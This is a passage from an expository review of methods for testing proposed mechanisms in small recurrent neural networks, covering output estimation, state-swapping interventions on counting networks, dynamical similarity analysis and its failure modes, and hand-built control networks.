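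He also found that only a few directions in the state matter for the answer. When the largest number came first, three directions accounted for 94–98% of the variation in the scores, and when it came second, a single direction accounted for 87–93%. These are partial results from sequences in which eight of the ten numbers were zero. When all ten are nonzero, the other eight can switch units on or off and change the product. Estimating the accuracy from these products would require knowing how often this happens and how often it changes the answer.

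### Progress on estimates since January 2026

The clearest progress so far is on feedforward networks, which pass their input through a series of layers once, rather than on recurrent ones. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) take a feedforward network with random weights and estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs without running it on any examples.

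Their method calculates how each layer changes the statistics of the activity. For example, if a ReLU unit's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The method starts with means and covariances and can add higher-order statistics, called cumulants, which measure how far the activity departs from a Gaussian distribution. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks.

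In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The method was especially good at estimating rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples, it kept its relative error below 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which that many samples would usually miss.

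The 432-weight network is a much harder case. Unrolled in time, it resembles a feedforward network with ten layers of 16 units. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the relative error of their method is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, for L hidden layers, n units per layer and cumulants up to order K. L/n is 1/64 for four layers of 256 units, so each additional order can reduce the error a lot, but it is 10/16 for ten layers of 16 units, so each order helps far less. The formula is also for networks with independent random weights, whereas a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, and training has adjusted them to work together.

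Wu and colleagues list deep, narrow and trained networks among the open problems. For trained networks, they suggest separating the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part, which their statistical method could handle. In the 432-weight network, the circuit that computes the maxima would be an obvious candidate for the structured part. The densely connected units are harder to classify. The network loses much of its accuracy without them, so treating their weights as random would probably give a poor estimate. No published method appears to have met the challenge by October 2026.

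## How can one test that a proposed mechanism is the one the network uses?

An explanation like the spiral proposed for the 432-weight network can fit everything observed so far and still be wrong. We can test it by checking its predictions, by changing the network's state and watching the output, or by comparing the network with others whose dynamics we know.

### Predicting states and errors

A proposed mechanism should let us predict the network's state on inputs that were not used to derive it. The prediction should also cover a whole trial without resets to the true state, because small errors can accumulate, as they did in the linearised sentiment LSTM.

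Predicting a network's mistakes, as the analysis of the ten-weight network did, is stronger evidence for a proposed mechanism than predicting its correct answers, which are weak evidence because every mechanism that solves the task predicts them.

Even a perfect forecast may not identify the mechanism if we don't know the input. Suppose a variable rises steadily, so that x = t, and follows

dx/dt = ax + u(t).

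The input u(t) = 1 − at produces exactly this rise for any value of a. At a = 0 the system is an integrator, at a = −0.5 it leaks, and at a = 0.5 it is unstable. To distinguish the three systems, we have to disturb the state. Two units of time after a push of 0.1, the displacement is still 0.1 in the integrator, but has shrunk to 0.04 in the leaky system and grown to 0.27 in the unstable one.

We know u in an artificial network, but usually not in a brain. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026) warn in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* that a model can reproduce recorded activity almost perfectly and still have the wrong dynamics. They cite earlier work in which models with features that the true system lacked often reproduced the activity better than models without them. Similarly, *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making*,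 a Princeton thesis, found that models could fit the activity of decision-making networks without having the same time constants.

### Swapping part of the state between two runs

Intervention is a stricter test because it changes the proposed memory directly. If a network stores a number on a line attractor, pushing the state along the line should change the output permanently, while the effect of a push across the line should fade. We could also remove part of the state, as Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did with the modifier plane in their GRU. However, removal often just makes the network perform worse, which many mechanisms would predict. Copying part of the state from one run into another can give a sharper prediction of a specific new output.

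Counting shows how this works. Suppose a network reads some items and then a trigger, and has to produce one response per item followed by an end marker. It could do this with either of two programs:

- Up-Down keeps one count, which goes up with each item and down with each response. It stops at zero.
- Up-Up keeps two totals, one for items and one for responses. It stops when they are equal.

Both programs always give the same output. Run A has had five items and three responses, and run B has had three items and two responses. We pause both runs and copy one variable from A into B.

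| Copied from A into B | Program | B's values afterwards | Responses still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Either | One left | 1 |
| Count | Up-Down | Count 2 | 2 |
| Item total | Up-Up | 5 items, 2 responses | 3 |
| Response total | Up-Up | 3 items, 3 responses | 0 |

Copying the whole state would not distinguish between the programs, because B would then continue as A. The test works only if we copy one variable and leave the others unchanged.

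Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) ran this test on trained GRUs and LSTMs in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. The networks learned from sequences of 1 to 20 items, with four of those numbers held out, and all reached more than 99% accuracy before the test.

Since a variable need not have its own unit, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which rotates the state space and copies only some of the rotated coordinates from one run to the other. It learns the rotation from 10,000 swaps by adjusting it until the outputs match the program's predictions. The score is the share of new swaps after which the network gets every remaining response and the end marker right.

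In one version of the task, the items came in three kinds and the responses used a different symbol. Here the GRUs scored 95% for Up-Down's count, but only 48% and 42% for Up-Up's two totals. The LSTMs scored 99% for the count and 54% for each total. The networks had therefore learned something much closer to Up-Down, although their answers fit both programs equally well.

The match was not exact, since swaps in the GRUs failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart. The count therefore behaves more like a graded quantity than a whole number in a computer program, as we would expect from a state that moves along a line.

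Grant and colleagues also showed why plots of units tracking a variable aren't enough to identify the network's mechanism. In an LSTM with 20 units, the activity of two units closely tracked the count. But copying their activity from one run to another produced the predicted output only 40% of the time, and the failures had no consistent pattern.

### When a swap succeeds for the wrong reason

A second version of the task used the same symbol for items and responses. Here the GRUs scored only 37% for the count, and no better than 40% for either total. The researchers then tried a looser method, which allows any invertible linear change of coordinates instead of only rotations, so the variables no longer have to lie at right angles. These are the scores for the GRUs:

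| Variable | Different symbols, rotation | Different symbols, linear | Same symbol, rotation | Same symbol, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count (Up-Down) | 95% | 99% | 37% | 99% |
| Item total (Up-Up) | 48% | 92% | 25% | 97% |
| Response total (Up-Up) | 42% | 92% | 40% | 98% |

With the looser method, both programs fit both versions. Grant and colleagues suggest that this may be because the count is the difference between the two totals. But a state that stored only the count could not supply the item total, because a count of 2 could come from five items and three responses or from eight and six. The high scores for the totals therefore mean that the state also held some record of the original number.

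A network can store a record without using it, as a small hand-built example shows. Let the state be (c, d), where c is the number of responses left and d is the original number of items. The network lowers c by 1 with each response, stops at zero, and never uses d, so it runs Up-Down. Run A is at (2, 5) and run B is at (1, 3).

If we copy only d from A, B moves to (1, 5) and still gives one more response, as it should if the network ignores d. But we can also describe the same state by d and c − d, which puts B at (3, −2). If we copy d = 5 from A and keep c − d = −2, c becomes 3 and B gives three more responses. Up-Up predicts exactly this, although the network only counts down. In these coordinates, copying the unused record d also changes the count c by the same amount.

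A rotation can't produce this result for every pair of runs, which is a good reason to prefer it. But a rotation can miss variables that the network uses if they don't lie at right angles to each other. The network may therefore use a program even if that program scores low with rotations, and a high score with the looser method isn't enough to show that it does.

The GRUs that used one symbol show that the looser score can be misleading. In a plot of one of them, the state moved along a line as the network read the items, jumped back, and then moved in the same direction during the responses, at a speed that depended on the number of items. Neither Up-Down nor Up-Up works this way. A third program, written to work this way, scored 89% with the looser method, less than Up-Down's 99%. Up-Down's high score shows that we can control the network through a count, but not that the network itself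 counts down.

### Comparing dynamics instead of shapes

One can also test a proposed mechanism by building or training a network that uses it and comparing that network with the one being explained. Many comparisons are geometric. Procrustes analysis, for example, rotates one network's states to lie as close as possible to the other's and measures the remaining distance. Such measures can separate networks by type of unit even when their fixed points are arranged in the same way, as in the 2019 population study.

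Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed dynamical similarity analysis, or DSA, which compares how the states change. It works as follows:

1. Record the states of both networks as they perform the task.
2. Join each state to a number of earlier states to make one long list of values.
3. Compress these lists to a smaller number of coordinates, and fit a matrix A that predicts each compressed list from the one before.
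4. Rotate or reflect one network's coordinates to make its matrix as similar as possible to the other's. The distance that remains is the score.

In symbols, the score is the smallest value of ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖ over all rotations and reflections C.

The earlier states supply information that a single measurement lacks. Suppose a state moves 60 degrees around a circle at each step and we see only its horizontal position, which goes through 1, ½, −½, −1, −½ and ½. The value ½ is sometimes followed by −½ and sometimes by 1, so the current value alone can't predict the next one. The rule x(t+1) = x(t) − x(t−1), which also uses the previous value, is exact. In nonlinear networks, a longer history can also make the motion nearly linear, so one matrix describes it everywhere, not only near a fixed point.

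The final step ignores differences in orientation. For instance, a 45-degree rotation turns the matrix with rows (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.5) into the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7), so the distance between them is zero.

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks of 50 units on the three-bit flip-flop. A simple classifier could identify the networks' architectures from the Procrustes distances between them, but it did little better than chance with DSA distances, which were all close to zero. This agrees with the similar fixed-point graphs from 2019, but it doesn't show that DSA can detect different mechanisms, because a method that always returned zero would also have passed this test.

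The next test guards against that. It used three noisy systems like the ones in the example with x = t: one with two attractors, one with a line attractor and one with a single stable point. The researchers chose the inputs so that all three followed the same average path. DSA separated them almost perfectly, while Procrustes analysis did not. The comparison somewhat favours DSA, because DSA used the individual noisy runs and Procrustes analysis used only the averages. But the result shows that small random disturbances contain enough information to tell the systems apart, just as the push of 0.1 did.

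DSA also separated standard networks from those that *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* produced with its similarity penalty. On context-dependent integration, the penalized networks were much further from the standard networks than the standard networks were from one another. But although the standard networks all used line attractors, they still grouped by the size of their starting weights. A nonzero distance is therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms until we know how far apart networks with the same mechanism usually are.

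### What a DSA distance can miss

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, argue that neither a small nor a large DSA distance supports a firm conclusion. They count two systems as the same if they are conjugate, which means we can match their states one to one so that taking a step in the first system and then translating the state gives the same result as translating first and then taking a step in the second. This matching can bend and stretch the state space, whereas DSA's last step allows only rotations and reflections.

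Stretching alone can make that step fail. The matrix of the two-unit network from the section on non-normal growth had rows (0.6, 4) and (0, 0.4). If we measure the second unit on a scale ten times finer, the rows become (0.6, 0.4) and (0, 0.4). The network is the same, but no rotation can bring the two matrices closer than 3.2, because rotation can't change a matrix's overall size. The full method avoids this error by rescaling the data before fitting the matrix, but rescaling doesn't undo bending.

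Godara and colleagues tested bending with a simple system whose state keeps a fixed share of its distance from ½ at every step. They compared it with the same system measured on a wavy scale. As the distortion grew, the DSA distance, adjusted for matrix size, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8, although the dynamics had not changed.

DSA could also judge two systems equivalent when they aren't conjugate. For example, suppose a system's state is a sequence of 0s and 1s that is endless in both directions, and each update shifts the sequence by one place. This system has two fixed points, all 0s and all 1s. The same system with three symbols has three fixed points, so the two can't be conjugate. Yet their complete linear descriptions, which DSA approximates, are equivalent up to a rotation in infinitely many dimensions.

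Godara and colleagues' alternative searches only for alignments that come from a one-to-one matching of states. On the wavy scale, its distance never went above about 0.08. But in all their experiments, they gave it a family of matchings that included the correct one. For two trained networks of 100 units, nobody would know which family to supply.

Inputs also complicate comparisons between networks, because two networks with the same recurrent dynamics can have states that change differently if their inputs differ. The Kempner Institute's *InputDSA* separates the recurrent and input-driven parts of these changes before comparing them.

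### Networks with known answers as controls

All of these tests can mislead, so we should first try them on networks whose mechanism we already know. This is the most reliable use of hand-built networks, because it doesn't assume that training would find the same design. For example, we could replace each unit of the flip-flop cube with 33 identical copies that share the feedback. The new network has 99 units but still exactly 27 fixed points, so we can see how many of them a search recovers. The network with an unused record of the item total is a similar control for swaps, where a method fails if it includes that total in the mechanism.

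Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on a hand-built ring attractor. When they bent the ring without breaking it, the DSA distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. They then removed neurons to open the ring into a line. The distance from the straightest line stayed close to zero while the network was clearly a line, and jumped almost to π/2 when it was nearly a complete ring. DSA therefore detected the change in mechanism and was largely insensitive to bending, which left the mechanism intact.

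Trained networks can serve as controls for methods that work from recordings, because we know their equations even if we don't fully understand them. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) released simulated datasets for this purpose, and the 2026 paper develops them into a toolkit. The toolkit trains networks on tasks, simulates recordings from them, and uses other models to infer the dynamics from those recordings. It then checks whether each model reproduces the activity, whether it adds features that the network lacks, and whether it infers the right inputs.

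The last check matters because a model can otherwise attribute to the inputs what the network's own dynamics produce. For example, if a one-bit memory keeps its value after a pulse, a model without memory could reproduce this by inferring an input that stays on for the whole delay.

The reverse error is to attribute to the network what its input produces. *JEDI* (Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. It presents a model that infers recurrent weights from recorded activity and can produce different weights for different conditions. One test used a known network driven by rhythms from 1 to 10 Hz. The eigenvalues of the inferred weights indicated faster rotation as the frequency rose, and the paper counts this as recovering the true dynamics. But the rhythm came from outside the network, and JEDI's equation has no term for an external input, so the inferred weights had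 to generate a rhythm that the original network had received as input.

JEDI's main result on fixed points is more convincing. The researchers fitted it to a network trained to see a direction, remember it and then respond. Earlier work had mapped this network's fixed points. JEDI reproduced the activity well (R² = 0.94), and its inferred weights produced a similar arrangement of fixed points, with one in the centre and one for each target in an approximate ring. The researchers judged the match by the shape of the plots, so this comparison doesn't show whether every point had the right stability or time constant.

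### When some units are out of sight

Brain recordings usually cover only a small share of the neurons, and the unrecorded ones can make a network appear to have attractors that it lacks. Suppose ten hidden units form a chain. A pulse of size z enters the first unit and moves to the next unit at each step. All ten also drive a single visible unit with weight 1, and the visible unit has no feedback of its own.

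The visible unit then holds the value z for ten steps and loses it on the next. All the full network's eigenvalues are zero, so it has no line attractor. But someone who recorded only this unit during those ten steps would find that y(t+1) = y(t), the equation of a line attractor, fits perfectly for pulses of any size.

A longer recording or an intervention would help, but more data of the same kind wouldn't, because every pulse looks like a stored number. If we push the visible unit up by 0.5, it loses the change at the next step, whereas a line attractor would keep it.

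With an artificial network we can record every unit and read every weight, so we can avoid this error. We would see that the visible unit doesn't feed back onto itself. The mechanism of a trained network is therefore much easier to test than that of a brain, even when both perform the same task.

### More than one correct description

Full access to the weights doesn't give us a unique explanation. For example, a network might have one unit for the number of items and another for the number of responses. It counts up the items, then counts up the responses, and stops when the totals match. But we can also describe its state by the number of responses left and the number already given. In this description, the number left counts down to zero as the network responds. We can translate each description exactly into the other, so both predict the same result for every input and every change to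 the state.

No experiment on this network could show that one description is right and the other wrong. Grant and colleagues accept this and don't try to distinguish programs that respond identically to every intervention. We can still prefer one description for a particular purpose. The two totals correspond to units, so they make it easier to predict the effect of damaging a unit. The number of responses left makes it easier to predict when the network will stop.

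This is different from the choice between Up-Up and a program that keeps only the number of responses left. That program discards the original number, so its state is the same after five items and three responses as after eight items and six responses. We can check whether a network's state preserves that difference and, separately, whether the difference affects later responses.
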